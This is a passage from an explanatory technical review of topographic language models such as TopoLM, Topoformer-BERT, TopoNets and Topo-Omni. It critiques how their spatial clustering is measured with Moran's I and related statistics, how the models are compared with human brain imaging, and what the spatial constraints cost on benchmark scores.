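With the values +1, −1, +1, −1, every product is −1 and $I$ is −1. The first arrangement scores 0.33 because one of its three pairs crosses the border between the two groups. A line of 100 units divided the same way would score 0.98.

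On a 28-by-28 sheet like TopoLM's, randomly placed values would give a score between about −0.04 and 0.04 in 95% of cases. TopoLM's non-topographic control scored 0.11 on a contrast between verbs and nouns, so it is safer to compare a topographic model's score with a control's than with zero.

Multiplying every value on a map by the same number leaves $I$ unchanged, so a map of tiny, meaningless differences can score as high as a map of large ones. Rathi and colleagues compute $I$ over the whole map, including units whose selectivity isn't significant. Setting those units to zero first would create large areas of identical values and inflate the score.

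Binhuraib and colleagues use a statistic that doesn't need a contrast. For each pair of units in Topoformer-BERT, they computed the correlation $R_{ij}$ between the units' responses to 300 random sentences and the distance $D_{ij}$ between the units on the sheet. The statistic is

$$t_{g,d} = r_s(-R_{ij},\, D_{ij}) \quad \text{for all pairs with } D_{ij} < d$$

where $r_s$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of the values themselves. It is 1 if similarity always falls as distance grows. Because similar clusters may recur in distant parts of a sheet, the researchers computed it for nine values of the maximum distance $d$ and averaged the results. Topoformer-BERT's positive scores came mainly from similarity dropping over very short distances.

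The row of three units used earlier to explain TopoLM's loss shows how this statistic differs from the smoothness score that Deb and colleagues use for TopoNets (the highest point minus the lowest on a curve of correlation against distance):

| Correlations (12, 23, 13) | Topoformer's statistic | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.8, 0.4) | 1 | 0.40 |
| (0.4, 0.8, 0.8) | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| (0.10, 0.10, 0.04) | 1 | 0.06 |

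Topoformer's statistic is equally high whether units are barely alike or strongly alike. The smoothness score distinguishes these cases, but it is also positive in the middle row, where the most distant pair is more alike than the average adjacent pair. Neither measure uses a linguistic distinction, so neither can show that a cluster corresponds to anything in language.

### Eight test suites in Topoformer-BERT

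Binhuraib and colleagues tested Topoformer-BERT on eight contrasts, each with 38 sentences on either side, or 76 in total.

| Suite | Contrast | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intactness | Normal or scrambled word order | A sentence about a soccer game, and the same words shuffled |
| Animacy | Living or non-living things | A galloping gnu; a warm oven |
| Concreteness | Concrete or abstract things | Peeling a banana; a motive for volunteering |
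| Visuomotor | Seeing or moving | Visualising a problem; gripping a rope |
| Semantic acceptability | True or false property | A sunflower, or a peanut, with yellow petals |
| Agreement | Matching or mismatched verb | "The authors that hurt the senator are good", or "is good" |
| Licensing | Matching or mismatched pronoun | Authors who hurt "themselves", or "himself" |
| Garden path | Misleading or clear opening | "As the criminal shot the woman", or "fled the woman" |

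For the animacy, concreteness and visuomotor suites, the researchers took words from earlier psychology and brain-imaging studies and had ChatGPT write a sentence of about ten words around each. They checked that the two sides of each suite were about equally predictable to GPT-2. The last four suites consist of minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a single word.

The researchers recorded the keys in the model's final layer, averaged each unit's activity over the tokens in a sentence, and ran a t-test for every unit. The maps for animacy, concreteness and visuomotor meaning had clear regions of opposite preference, and the pattern differed between contrasts. The minimal pairs produced weak patterns or none. The published figure understates this difference because its colour scale runs to $p = 10^{-10}$ for the first four suites but only to $p = 0.01$ for the minimal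 pairs.

Two features of the design probably contribute to the gap. The sentences about living and non-living things also differ in subject matter (savannas and kitchens, for instance), so the animacy map may partly be a map of topics. Minimal pairs avoid this problem but leave much less difference to detect. When two eight-word sentences differ only in "are" and "is", averaging over the whole sentence dilutes the difference. The weak agreement map therefore doesn't show that the model is insensitive to agreement.

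The researchers also trained a classifier to tell which side of a contrast a sentence came from, using the 50 main directions of variation in the keys. It did well on the broad contrasts in meaning and poorly on the minimal pairs. On licensing, it was right only about 18% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Binhuraib and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since each suite had only about 60 sentences for training and 16 for testing. Minimal pairs would worsen the problem, because a test sentence may be nearly identical to a training sentence with the opposite label.

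The non-topographic control had similar accuracies, although its maps had no visible organisation. Topoformer-BERT's layout makes the distinctions visible on a map, but there is no sign that the model encodes them better as a result.

### Small deviations from a shared pattern

Average activity in Topoformer-BERT was almost the same for living and non-living things, and the same was true of concrete and abstract sentences. A unit that was highly active for animals was also highly active for ovens, although a map of t-values can give the impression that one region is active for living things and another for non-living things.

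Suppose a unit's activity averages 5.0 for animate sentences and 5.1 for inanimate ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across sentences. With 38 sentences on each side, the standard error of the difference is 0.023, so $t$ is about 4.4 and $p$ is far below 0.001. The unit would appear clearly selective on the map, although its average activity differs by only 2% between the two categories.

The control and an unrelated off-the-shelf sentence model also had nearly identical average patterns for animate and inanimate sentences, so the spatial constraints did not cause this similarity. In all three models, the usual level of activity apparently varies far more from unit to unit than between the two categories. The differences between categories may still matter to the model, since later computations can subtract a constant level of activity, but a coloured patch on the map is not a separate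 centre for animals. Binhuraib and colleagues add that the directions along which the sheet was organised were not easy to interpret, and that a single unit may help represent several concepts.

### Clusters by temporal window

Deb and colleagues grouped units in TopoNets based on GPT-Neo-125M by how much of the preceding text affects their responses, rather than by meaning. They looked for a counterpart to the shorter and longer spans of text reported in human language cortex.

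Their method comes from Skrill and Norman-Haignere, in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*. It replaces one word in a passage with another and measures how much a unit's response changes at increasing distances from the swap. Averaging over many passages and swaps gives a curve, the unit's temporal integration window. If $\Delta$ is the distance from the swapped word, the formula fitted to the curve is

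$$\theta[\Delta] \approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a} + (1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}$$

The first term is a power law, which has a long tail, and the second is an exponential, which dies away quickly. The number $c$ sets the mixture, from 0 for a pure exponential to 1 for a pure power law. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 2$, both within the ranges in the TopoNets maps, the two shapes are very different:

| Distance from the swap | Exponential | Power law |
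|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| 10 | Below 0.001 | 0.30 |

A unit with the exponential window responds mostly to the last word or two, while a unit with the power-law window still responds to a word ten places back.

Exponential windows dominated the early layers of the TopoNets and power-law windows dominated the middle layers, as Skrill and Norman-Haignere had found in ordinary language models. Within layers, Deb and colleagues found clusters of units with exponential windows, clusters with power-law windows, and a third kind that fit neither shape. Their figure caption labels the third kind "sentence-yoked", which suggests that these windows stretch or shrink with the sentence instead of covering a fixed number of words. But the label doesn't describe how quickly the windows fade, and the main text doesn't explain the third kind.

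The maps are also hard to interpret. In the formula, a higher $a$ means a faster decline, although Deb and colleagues write that it means a slower one. At a distance of 10, raising $a$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the power-law term from 0.30 to 0.15. Their layer-by-layer maps show $a$ and $b$ but not $c$, which determines which shape dominates. In a unit with $c$ near 0, the value of $a$ makes almost no difference to the window, so a patch of high or low $a$ there would mean very little.

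Such clusters are unsurprising. TopoLoss gives neighbouring units similar incoming weights, so swapping a word changes their responses by similar amounts and their windows should be similar. If a layer contains units with different windows, smoothing the weights will tend to group units with similar windows into patches.

### How smoothness alone produces clusters

The same reasoning applies to every contrast. Suppose that someone splits a set of sentences into two groups at random and maps the difference in each unit's average response. The contrast is meaningless. But if two neighbouring units correlate at 0.7 across sentences, a split that happens to raise one unit's difference will usually raise the other's too, and over many random splits their differences will also correlate at about 0.7. The expected score for such a map is roughly

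$$I \approx \frac{\bar r_{\text{near}} - \bar r_{\text{all}}}{1-\bar r_{\text{all}}}$$

where $\bar r_{\text{near}}$ is the average correlation between neighbours and $\bar r_{\text{all}}$ is the average over all pairs. With values of 0.7 and 0.1, the random contrast would score about 0.67. (This is an approximation for large sheets, derived from the formula for Moran's I.)

When Rathi and colleagues tested Topoformer-BERT on verbs and nouns, for example, only 10.61% of its units were significantly selective, but the whole map had a Moran's I of 0.66. On a second set of words, no units were significantly selective, yet the maps still had a Moran's I of about 0.60. Such strong clustering therefore reflects a property of the sheet and is not evidence of selectivity for verbs or nouns.

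To get around this problem, Rathi and colleagues also computed an "island" version of Moran's I. It covers only connected groups of significant units, computes a score for each group and averages the scores. Topoformer-BERT's score on the first set of words then fell to −0.51, which they interpret as dispersion, meaning that neighbouring values tend to differ. However, small islands produce negative scores automatically. If all $n$ units in an island are neighbours of each other, the formula always gives

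$$I = -\frac{1}{n-1}$$

whatever the units' values are. That is −1 for two units, −0.5 for three in an L-shape and −0.33 for a 2-by-2 block. A score of −0.51 may therefore mean only that the islands were tiny. The average also gives an island of three units as much weight as an island of 300.

AlKhamissi and colleagues use the island version for Topo-Omni, and find higher scores than in the non-topographic control for every contrast they tested, but a smooth sheet would be expected to beat the control whether or not its clusters meant anything. The strength of the selectivity is more informative, and among the contrasts that used written text it varied a great deal:

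| Contrast | Difference between the two sides (d′) | Selective units |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences or non-words | 1.39 | 622 |
| Arithmetic or stories | 0.54 | 586 |
| False beliefs or outdated photographs | 0.15 | 598 |

The last contrast comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think. One set of questions is about a person's mistaken belief, and the other is about a photograph that no longer matches the scene. The responses to the two sets overlap almost entirely, with a d′ of 0.15, meaning that their averages differ by 0.15 standard deviations. No unit passed the significance threshold of 0.001 that AlKhamissi and colleagues used for the other maps, so they relaxed it to 0.05.

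They nevertheless report $t = 25.4$ for this contrast, from a test that treats the 598 units as separate observations. Neighbouring units on a smooth sheet have largely the same signal, so the 598 units provide far fewer than 598 independent measurements, and the t-value exaggerates how certain the result is.

### Significance, repetition and prediction

Shuffling the sentence labels would give a better baseline than a control model. One would randomly assign the same sentences to the two sides of the contrast, recompute the map, and repeat this a thousand times to check whether the real contrast produces larger clusters, or more significant units, than the shuffled ones. The sheet is equally smooth in every case, so only the linguistic distinction could explain a difference.

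Smoothness also makes false positives more convincing, because units that pass a significance test by chance will often be adjacent on a smooth sheet and look like a small cluster, whereas in an ordinary model they are scattered. Correcting for the number of tests lowers this risk.

It isn't known whether the clusters would reappear if the models were trained again from different starting weights. Rathi and colleagues trained one TopoLM and one control, and Deb and colleagues trained one model at each strength of TopoLoss. A cluster's position on the sheet is arbitrary, so repeated runs would have to be compared in other ways, such as whether the same contrasts reach significance, whether the clusters are similar in size, and whether units that prefer living things also tend to prefer concrete ones.

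As of late 2026, no outside group appears to have replicated any of these language-model maps. The closest are the tests of Topoformer-BERT in TopoLM, but two of Topoformer's three authors, Binhuraib and Blauch, also worked on TopoLM. TopoLM and Topo-Omni have three authors in common.

Predicting clusters in advance would be more persuasive than interpreting a map afterwards. Binhuraib and colleagues chose their contrasts from earlier research and expected weaker effects for the minimal pairs, but they did not predict which units would group together. Deb and colleagues had reason to look for short and long windows, but not for the third group. A stricter test would name one contrast that should produce clusters and a closely related one that shouldn't. Rathi and colleagues' work on verbs and nouns is closer to this standard, because brain-imaging studies had already reported which distinctions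 to expect.

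## Comparisons of model clusters with human brain imaging

A cluster in a model can resemble an area of the brain in three ways. Its units can respond most strongly to the same stimuli, the model's map can be about as clustered as the brain's, or the cluster can sit in the same place relative to other clusters. For language, researchers have tested only the first two. AlKhamissi and colleagues state that Topo-Omni's sheet does not model the relative positions of brain areas, and TopoLM has no counterpart to anatomical regions.

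A cluster's position on a sheet is arbitrary, but researchers could still compare locations by checking whether functions that are neighbours in the brain are also neighbours in the model. None of the language-model papers does this.

### Language-selective clusters in TopoLM

Rathi and colleagues used the localizer to find TopoLM's language-selective units, then grouped them into clusters. They started from the most selective unit in a layer and kept adding the most selective neighbour until no neighbour passed the significance threshold. They repeated this with the remaining units and discarded clusters of fewer than ten units. They found several clusters across the model's layers.

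To measure response profiles, they used new stimuli of four kinds, taken from earlier brain-imaging work:

| Stimulus | Real word meanings | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Yes | Yes |
| Unconnected words | Yes | No |
| "Jabberwocky" sentences, with non-words as content words | No | Yes |
| Unconnected non-words | No | No |

The human language network responds most to sentences, less to unconnected words and Jabberwocky, and least to non-words. Most of TopoLM's clusters had similar response profiles, as the brain's language areas do. They responded more to sentences than to Jabberwocky or non-words, but no more to sentences than to unconnected words. The non-topographic control also did not reproduce the human pattern, so Rathi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the underlying transformer rather than the spatial loss.

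The way they measured responses may also have contributed. They defined a cluster's response as the average absolute activation of its units, which ignores minus signs. If a unit's activation is −3 for non-words and −1 for sentences, a t-test on the signed values would count the unit as selective for sentences, even though its absolute activation is three times as high for non-words. fMRI signals don't have this ambiguity because researchers measure them as a rise or fall from a resting baseline.

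The clusters agree partly because of how Rathi and colleagues chose them. Every cluster consists of units that respond more to sentences than to non-words, so sentences will nearly always rank above non-words. Only the responses to unconnected words and Jabberwocky could easily have differed between clusters. The published comparison also leaves out clusters of 100 units (an eighth of a sheet) or fewer.

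### Nouns and verbs

For a finer distinction, Rathi and colleagues used fMRI data from *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (Hauptman, Elli and colleagues, 2024). Blindfolded participants heard pairs of words and rated how similar their meanings were. The nouns named birds, mammals, natural places and man-made places. The verbs described light ("to sparkle"), sounds ("to squeak"), and actions of the hand or mouth. The study compared 22 sighted people with 21 who had been blind from birth, and Rathi and colleagues reanalysed the sighted group's left-hemisphere data.

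Verbs produced stronger responses than nouns in and around the left middle temporal gyrus, on the side of the brain. Nouns produced stronger responses in four other areas, including the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe. Some of these areas lie outside the frontal and temporal language network, and Hauptman and colleagues describe the noun areas as a semantic network. The comparison is therefore more about how word meanings are laid out across the cortex than about how the language network is organised internally. It also can't separate grammar from meaning, because all the nouns name animals or places and all the verbs describe events.

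For the contrast between nouns and verbs, Moran's I (a measure of how similar neighbouring values are) was 0.96 for the brain map and averaged 0.48 for TopoLM's maps and 0.11 for the control's. Every noun came with "the" and every verb with "to", but the clusters became more distinct when Rathi and colleagues removed these words, which suggests that TopoLM was not merely separating "the" from "to".

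### How much clustering comes from blurring

A voxel combines the activity of many neurons, so an fMRI map is smoother than the underlying activity. To imitate this, Rathi and colleagues applied readout sampling before calculating selectivity. Readout sampling replaces each unit's activation with a weighted average of the activations around it. The weights follow a bell curve with a full width at half maximum (FWHM) of 2 mm, and they set adjacent units 1 mm apart. A unit one step from the centre therefore counts half as much as the centre, and a unit two steps away counts one sixteenth as much.

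Readout sampling raised TopoLM's score from 0.48 to 0.81, but it also raised the control's from 0.11 to 0.60. Blurring makes neighbours alike because their averages include many of the same units. If the original values are independent noise, the correlation between two blurred values a distance $d$ apart is

$$\rho(d) = 2^{-2(d/w)^2}$$

where $w$ is the FWHM. With $w = 2$, the correlation is 0.71 for neighbours side by side and 0.50 for diagonal neighbours. Each unit has four of each, so pure noise should have a Moran's I of about 0.60, which is exactly the control's score.

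| Map of nouns against verbs | Before readout sampling | After readout sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise (calculated) | 0 | 0.60 |
| Non-topographic control | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Topoformer-BERT | 0.66 | 0.85 |

TopoLM's 0.81 is still well above what noise would give, so its clusters are not just a product of blurring. The score's closeness to the brain's 0.96 is much less informative, because it depends on the assumed distance between units, and a transformer's units have no physical size. With a kernel of 4 mm instead of 2 mm, noise alone would score 0.88. With 8 mm, it would score 0.97, slightly more than the brain.

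The brain's score also reflects blurring. Hauptman and colleagues smoothed their data along the cortical surface with a 6 mm kernel, in addition to the averaging within each voxel. If the points on the surface are about 2 mm apart, the formula gives 0.86 for smoothed noise. The brain map also averages 22 people whose functional areas differ slightly in location, which removes fine detail. A fairer test would blur the model and the brain equally relative to the spacing between measured points, and report each score next to the score for noise.

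Topoformer-BERT scores higher than TopoLM both before and after readout sampling, even though few of its units are selective for nouns or verbs. Rathi and colleagues suggest that so few are selective partly because Topoformer's spatial constraints apply only to attention, which mainly tracks relationships between tokens, and these stimuli are only one or two words long. Topoformer-BERT has some language-selective clusters when tested with whole sentences. It was trained on much less text than TopoLM, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the spatial method.

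### Concrete and abstract words

A better test compares two contrasts on the same sheet. In a 2014 study, Rachel Moseley and Friedemann Pulvermüller had 18 people silently read single words in the scanner, with 40 words in each of four groups:

| | Nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | rice, goose | knit, poke |
| Abstract | clue, guide | heal, dwell |

A brain imaging study found that concrete nouns and concrete verbs produced different responses in the regions examined, but abstract nouns and abstract verbs did not. The researchers concluded that local activity in these regions reflects meaning rather than grammatical class.

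TopoLM's maps fit this pattern. Moran's I was 0.80 for the contrast between concrete nouns and concrete verbs, and 0.23 for the same contrast with abstract words. The control scored 0.11 and 0.12, respectively. Readout sampling did not change the overall result.

The gap between TopoLM's scores on the two contrasts is some of the best evidence that its clusters correspond to something in language. If the smoothness of the sheet alone explained the scores, both contrasts should have scored about the same, as they did in Topoformer-BERT (0.60 and 0.61). Blurring and differences between models can't explain the gap, because both TopoLM scores come from the same units.

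However, the gap has a simpler explanation than a brain-like organisation of word classes. "Goose" and "knit" belong in very different texts, while "clue" and "guide" are less distinct from "heal" and "dwell". A model that groups units by the topics they respond to would therefore also separate the concrete words more clearly. Some words are also ambiguous without a surrounding sentence, such as "guide", which can be a noun or a verb. Matching the two contrasts for the distance between their words in an ordinary language model would help to separate these explanations.

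The match with the brain is also looser than it appears from the numbers. Moseley and Pulvermüller compared average responses within chosen regions, and Rathi and colleagues had no brain map from which to compute a Moran's I. Rathi and colleagues instead matched the presence or absence of a difference in the brain with strong or weak clustering in the model.

### Matching Topoformer to responses to 1,000 sentences

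Binhuraib and colleagues compared Topoformer-BERT with the brain without choosing a contrast in advance. Five people each read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a scanner, one every few seconds. In five left-hemisphere language areas, the researchers selected the voxels that responded at least slightly more to sentences than to non-words. They did not spatially smooth the data.

They then looked for patterns that the voxels and the model's units had in common, using a method called partial least squares singular value decomposition (PLS-SVD). Let $X$ be a table of brain responses with a row for each sentence and a column for each voxel, and $Y$ the same kind of table for the model's units. Once each column is centred on its average, $X^\top Y$ contains a number for every pairing of a voxel with a unit, which is large if the two tend to rise and fall on the same sentences. PLS-SVD splits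 this matrix into components:

$$X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$$

Each column of $U$ is a set of weights on the voxels, the matching column of $V$ is a set of weights on the units, and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each pairing. The components are ordered from strongest to weakest.

With two voxels and two units, for example, the matrix might be

$$X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

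Voxel 1 (the top row) goes up with both units, while voxel 2 goes up with unit 1 and down with unit 2. The first component therefore pairs voxel 1 with the sum of the units (strength 4.24), and the second pairs voxel 2 with their difference (strength 1.41).

With thousands of voxels, the method will always find some pairing that fits the data by chance. In *Brain-like functional organization in Topographic Transformer models of language processing*, Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2024) therefore computed the weights from 80% of the sentences and used the other 20% to check whether the brain's score on each component still correlated with the model's. In the final layer, the correlation was generally significant for the first two components of the queries, keys, values and outputs, but not for most later components. The correlations were modest (the plot's scale stops at 0.25), and the data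 were noisy because each person read each sentence only once.

Two controls suggest that the match is related to language. Brain areas involved in movement aligned much less well with the model, and an untrained Topoformer-BERT had no significant alignment with the language areas.

However, PLS-SVD takes no account of where any voxel or unit is. If a matrix $Q$ shuffles or rotates the model's units, $Y$ becomes $YQ$ and the weights become $Q^\top V$. The model's scores are then

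$$YQ\,Q^\top V = YV$$

so they don't change. Scrambling Topoformer's sheet would leave the alignment exactly as it was. Binhuraib and colleagues expected a non-topographic BERT to align about equally well, and it did. In their view, the advantage of the Topoformer is that one can plot a component's weights on the sheet and see a pattern.

Smooth maps of the brain and the model can look like a match side by side even when the underlying responses are unrelated. In one participant, for example, the third component's weights formed smooth patterns in both the brain and the model, but the two did not align.

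### Brain-alignment scores

Rathi and colleagues tested how well TopoLM predicts brain responses, using the language version of Brain-Score. For each dataset, they fitted a weighted sum of TopoLM's activations to the recorded responses, then correlated the predictions with responses to held-out text. Averaged over four datasets, TopoLM scored 0.78 and the control 0.80, a difference that was not significant.

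They also compared the models using representational similarity analysis, which checks whether pairs of sentences that produce similar activity in the model also produce similar activity in the brain. The two methods disagree about which model is better:

| Brain data | Higher score with weighted sums | Higher score with similarity analysis |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, 5 people, stories | TopoLM | Control |
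| fMRI, 9 and 6 people, short passages | Control | TopoLM |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface, 5 people, sentences | Control | Control |
| fMRI, 5 people, 1,000 sentences | TopoLM | Not reported |

The electrode data are so noisy that Rathi and colleagues warn against relying on the average from the similarity analysis. On the other datasets, neither model is consistently better.

Like PLS-SVD, both methods give the same result when the units are rotated or shuffled, so neither can measure how brain-like their layout is. Rathi and colleagues used them to check whether the spatial loss had made TopoLM's representations less like the brain's, and the results suggest it had not.

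A stricter method pairs single units with single voxels, as Margalit and colleagues did for vision. Rotating the units would change the score, but shuffling them would not. Using this method, Deb and colleagues report noise-adjusted correlations of 0.60 for a TopoNet version of ResNet-18 and 0.54 for TDANN. They published no brain-alignment scores for their language models.

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested Topo-Omni's brain alignment only in visual areas, using fMRI recordings of eight people looking at photographs. Across 12 regions, its scores were within 0.005 of those of the original Qwen model and the control trained without the spatial loss.

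### Cognitive networks in Topo-Omni

For language, AlKhamissi and colleagues used the stimuli and public fMRI data (six people) from a 14-minute localizer, a procedure that locates many brain areas at once. The participants heard the verbal material, while Topo-Omni received it as text, which bypassed its audio encoder.

The researchers found units for three networks that are distinct in the human brain: the language network, the theory-of-mind network, and the multiple-demand network, which becomes active during many kinds of difficult tasks.

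Judging by d′, only the language units were strongly selective. The name "multiple demand" implies a response to many difficult tasks, but the contrast compared arithmetic problems with questions about beliefs and photographs. Units that respond to numbers but not to difficulty would also pass this test. One could check for this by testing the same units on easy and hard versions of a task without numbers.

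Topo-Omni's advantage over the control in island Moran's I was much smaller for these three systems than for sights and sounds, which were used to compute the spatial loss. AlKhamissi and colleagues directly compared the degree of clustering with the brain's only for voices. They mapped the contrast between voices and other sounds in a dataset of 218 people and found no significant difference in clustering between Topo-Omni and the brain. The control's clustering was much weaker. The degrees of freedom in the published tests imply that Topo-Omni's voice-selective units formed 79 groups and the control's formed 418.

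Blurring also affects this comparison. AlKhamissi and colleagues removed units that were not significant and then blurred the remaining map with a 4 mm kernel, whereas Rathi and colleagues blurred activations before computing selectivity. Blurring a finished map spreads a single isolated unit into a smooth patch, and the researchers acknowledge that the control's clusters arise mainly this way. The maps in the main figures use an 8 mm kernel, which makes them look even smoother.

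The model's response profiles were about as close to the brain's with the spatial loss as without it. AlKhamissi and colleagues measured responses to ten kinds of stimulus in five visual areas and one speech area, and correlated each human profile with the matching model profile. The average correlation was 0.51 for Topo-Omni and 0.49 for the control. They did not report this comparison for the language, multiple-demand or theory-of-mind networks.

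The researchers also used Topo-Omni to find two networks they believe were previously undescribed, one for animals and one for natural landscapes. They sorted two-second film clips into groups by content, using another model's representations to propose the groups and Topo-Omni's selectivity to decide when to stop dividing them. In fMRI data from 83 people who had watched the same films, the animal and landscape scenes each produced stronger responses than the other scenes in parts of the prefrontal cortex, mostly on the right.

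This is a rare case of a topographic model suggesting where to look before anyone examined the brain data, but the evidence is thin. The 135 animal segments came from one nature film and all 105 landscape segments came from one mountain-biking film, so each contrast compares one film with all the others, which may also differ in music, pace or excitement. The discovery also did not depend on the arrangement of units on the sheet. The score used to decide when to stop was the median selectivity over all units, regardless of position, and AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a non-topographic version of the model could serve as well.

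### Is the language network uniform inside?

Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain's language network is organised, and whether a model's clusters count as brain-like depends on the answer. In a 2024 review, which Rathi and colleagues quote, Evelina Fedorenko, Anna Ivanova and Tamar Regev argue that all the language areas have similar response profiles, and that apparent differences between areas are not reliable even in large studies. By this standard, TopoLM's clusters are brain-like because their response profiles are also similar.

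Other evidence suggests that parts of the language network differ in their window, the amount of preceding text that affects a response. In 2011, Yulia Lerner and colleagues used a narrated story to map a hierarchy of brain areas with progressively longer windows. In 2020, however, Idan Blank and Fedorenko found no evidence of such differences between language areas. Regev and colleagues then recorded from electrodes inside patients' skulls, which pick up much smaller groups of neurons than fMRI does. In 2024 they reported three kinds of neural population, with windows of roughly one, four and six words, interleaved throughout the language network.

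These findings can all be true. If every language area contains a similar mixture of short and long windows, the areas will look alike on average even though each one varies internally. The hierarchy in Lerner's study extends beyond the language network, from areas that process sound to areas that process whole stories.

The human data that Binhuraib and colleagues collected also suggest some internal organisation. In each of the five language areas, nearby voxels had more similar responses to sentences than distant voxels. The researchers shuffled the voxels to confirm that this smoothness was not due to chance, and ruled out blurring from the step that fits each brain to a standard template. But the movement-related areas were also significantly smooth, and scanner blur, the pulse and head movements can make neighbouring voxels alike. So the smoothness alone doesn't show that the language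 network has subdivisions with different functions.

Deb and colleagues say the short- and long-window clusters in TopoNets reproduce what researchers have found in human language cortex, but they compared their maps with published descriptions rather than with recordings. Their models have features that match each side of the debate over whether the cortex is organized as a hierarchy or an interleaved arrangement. The shift from short to longer windows between early and middle layers resembles a hierarchy, while the patches within a layer are closer to an interleaved arrangement. Measuring the size and spacing of the patches would make the comparison stricter, but would require equally detailed maps from people.

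TopoLM's results don't show whether the units within each cluster have similar windows. Rathi and colleagues averaged each response over all the units in a cluster, so two clusters with the same mixture of short and long windows would have the same profile, just as two brain areas would. Varied windows might also help explain why TopoLM responds as strongly to unconnected words as to sentences, since a unit affected only by the current word can hardly distinguish a sentence from the same words in a random order. Applying the word-swapping method used on TopoNets to TopoLM's language-selective units would show whether most of them have such short windows.

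## Effects on benchmark scores, compression and training cost

A topographic model has to satisfy a spatial constraint as well as predict text, so one would expect it to predict text somewhat less well. Truong and Hasson point out that machine-learning researchers have often pushed the other way, making image classifiers more accurate by penalising units for having correlated activations or similar incoming weights. The published scores mostly fit this expectation:

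| Model and test | Topographic model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM, perplexity (lower is better) | 21.7 | 19.4 |
| TopoLM, BLiMP | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| TopoLM, GLUE | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Topoformer-BERT, GLUE | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| Topo-Omni, OmniBench | 43.78% | 43.70% |

### Models trained from scratch

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Rathi and colleagues report a final loss on held-out text of 3.075 for TopoLM and 2.966 for the control. The difference of 0.109 makes TopoLM's perplexity 11.5% higher, because $e^{0.109} \approx 1.115$.

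This gap in loss is sizeable for such a small model, although the TopoLM paper concludes that the layout comes at "virtually no cost to performance". In the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted to their own language models in 2022, limited size adds $406.4/N^{0.34}$ to the loss of a model with $N$ parameters. That is 0.71 for 129 million parameters, about TopoLM's size, and 0.82 for 85 million. By this estimate, the spatial loss hurt the model about as much as removing a third of its parameters would. The estimate is rough because DeepMind used different training text.

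BLiMP tests grammar with minimal pairs, and a model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. TopoLM scored lower than the control in every category and five points lower overall. Guessing would score 0.50, so this gap is about a fifth of the control's advantage over guessing. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs, too many for the choice of test sentences to explain the gap, but chance differences between training runs might explain it.

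GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and researchers fine-tune a model on each task before testing it. TopoLM's three-point lead on GLUE is hard to interpret because Rathi and colleagues kept the spatial loss on during fine-tuning. They suggest that it acted as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting its training examples too closely. If so, the benefit may come from the fine-tuning stage alone. Fine-tuning TopoLM without the spatial loss would show whether the layout it learned in pretraining helps.

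Binhuraib and colleagues compared Topoformer-BERT with two ordinary models, one with a single attention head per layer and one with several. They trained Topoformer-BERT for 12 hours and used the same procedure for the single-head model.

| GLUE task | Several heads | One head | Topoformer-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI, two test sets) | 83.0, 83.2 | 81.1, 81.5 | 80.1, 80.1 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
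| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 84.8 | 82.1 | 75.1 |
| Inference, small dataset (RTE) | 54.7 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| Matching questions to answers (QNLI) | 88.5 | 87.6 | 86.6 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 86.9 | 86.7 | 86.0 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 86.4 | 84.8 | 81.5 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 43.7 | 47.5 | 46.3 |
| Average | 78.1 | 76.9 | 75.3 |

Using a single head lowered the average score by 1.2 points, and adding the spatial constraints lowered it by another 1.6. STS-B fell by seven points, which accounts for nearly half of the second drop, and MRPC fell by 3.3, which accounts for more than a fifth. STS-B, MRPC and QQP all test how well a model compares the meanings of two sentences, but the QQP score barely changed. QQP has hundreds of thousands of training examples, while the other two have only a few thousand each. The spatial constraints may therefore lower scores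 most when a model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining. RTE provides little evidence either way, since both single-head models did hardly better than guessing.

Deb and colleagues report the language scores for TopoNets only as plots. They describe the GPT-Neo versions as comparable to the control on BLiMP and the NanoGPT versions as close to it, with small drops as $\tau$ rises. They also trained NanoGPT models on 1 billion to 10 billion tokens, and the gap to the control did not seem to widen. That is encouraging, but if accuracy rises more slowly as the training text grows, closing a constant gap takes more and more text.

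Prediction error is a more sensitive measure than BLiMP, but a plot for the GPT-Neo models probably shows losses on an axis labelled perplexity. The axis runs from 4.6 to 5.0, and a model of this size trained on Wikipedia could not plausibly reach a perplexity of 5 on general web text, when TopoLM's is about 22 on the kind of text it trained on. If the values are losses, the true perplexities are roughly 100 to 150. An increase of 0.1 on the plot would then mean a perplexity about 10% higher, and the models with strong smoothing would be noticeably worse at prediction.

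Deb and colleagues also checked that TopoNets can learn new material through LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices. On Shakespeare's text, the loss fell by about 0.36 for the control and by 0.40 to 0.42 for two TopoNets. On Python code, it fell by 0.61 for the control and by 0.64 to 0.73 for the TopoNets. They take the larger improvements as a sign that TopoNets and LoRA work well together. But a model that starts with a higher loss has more room to improve, so the final losses would be a better comparison.

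### Fine-tuning a model that already works

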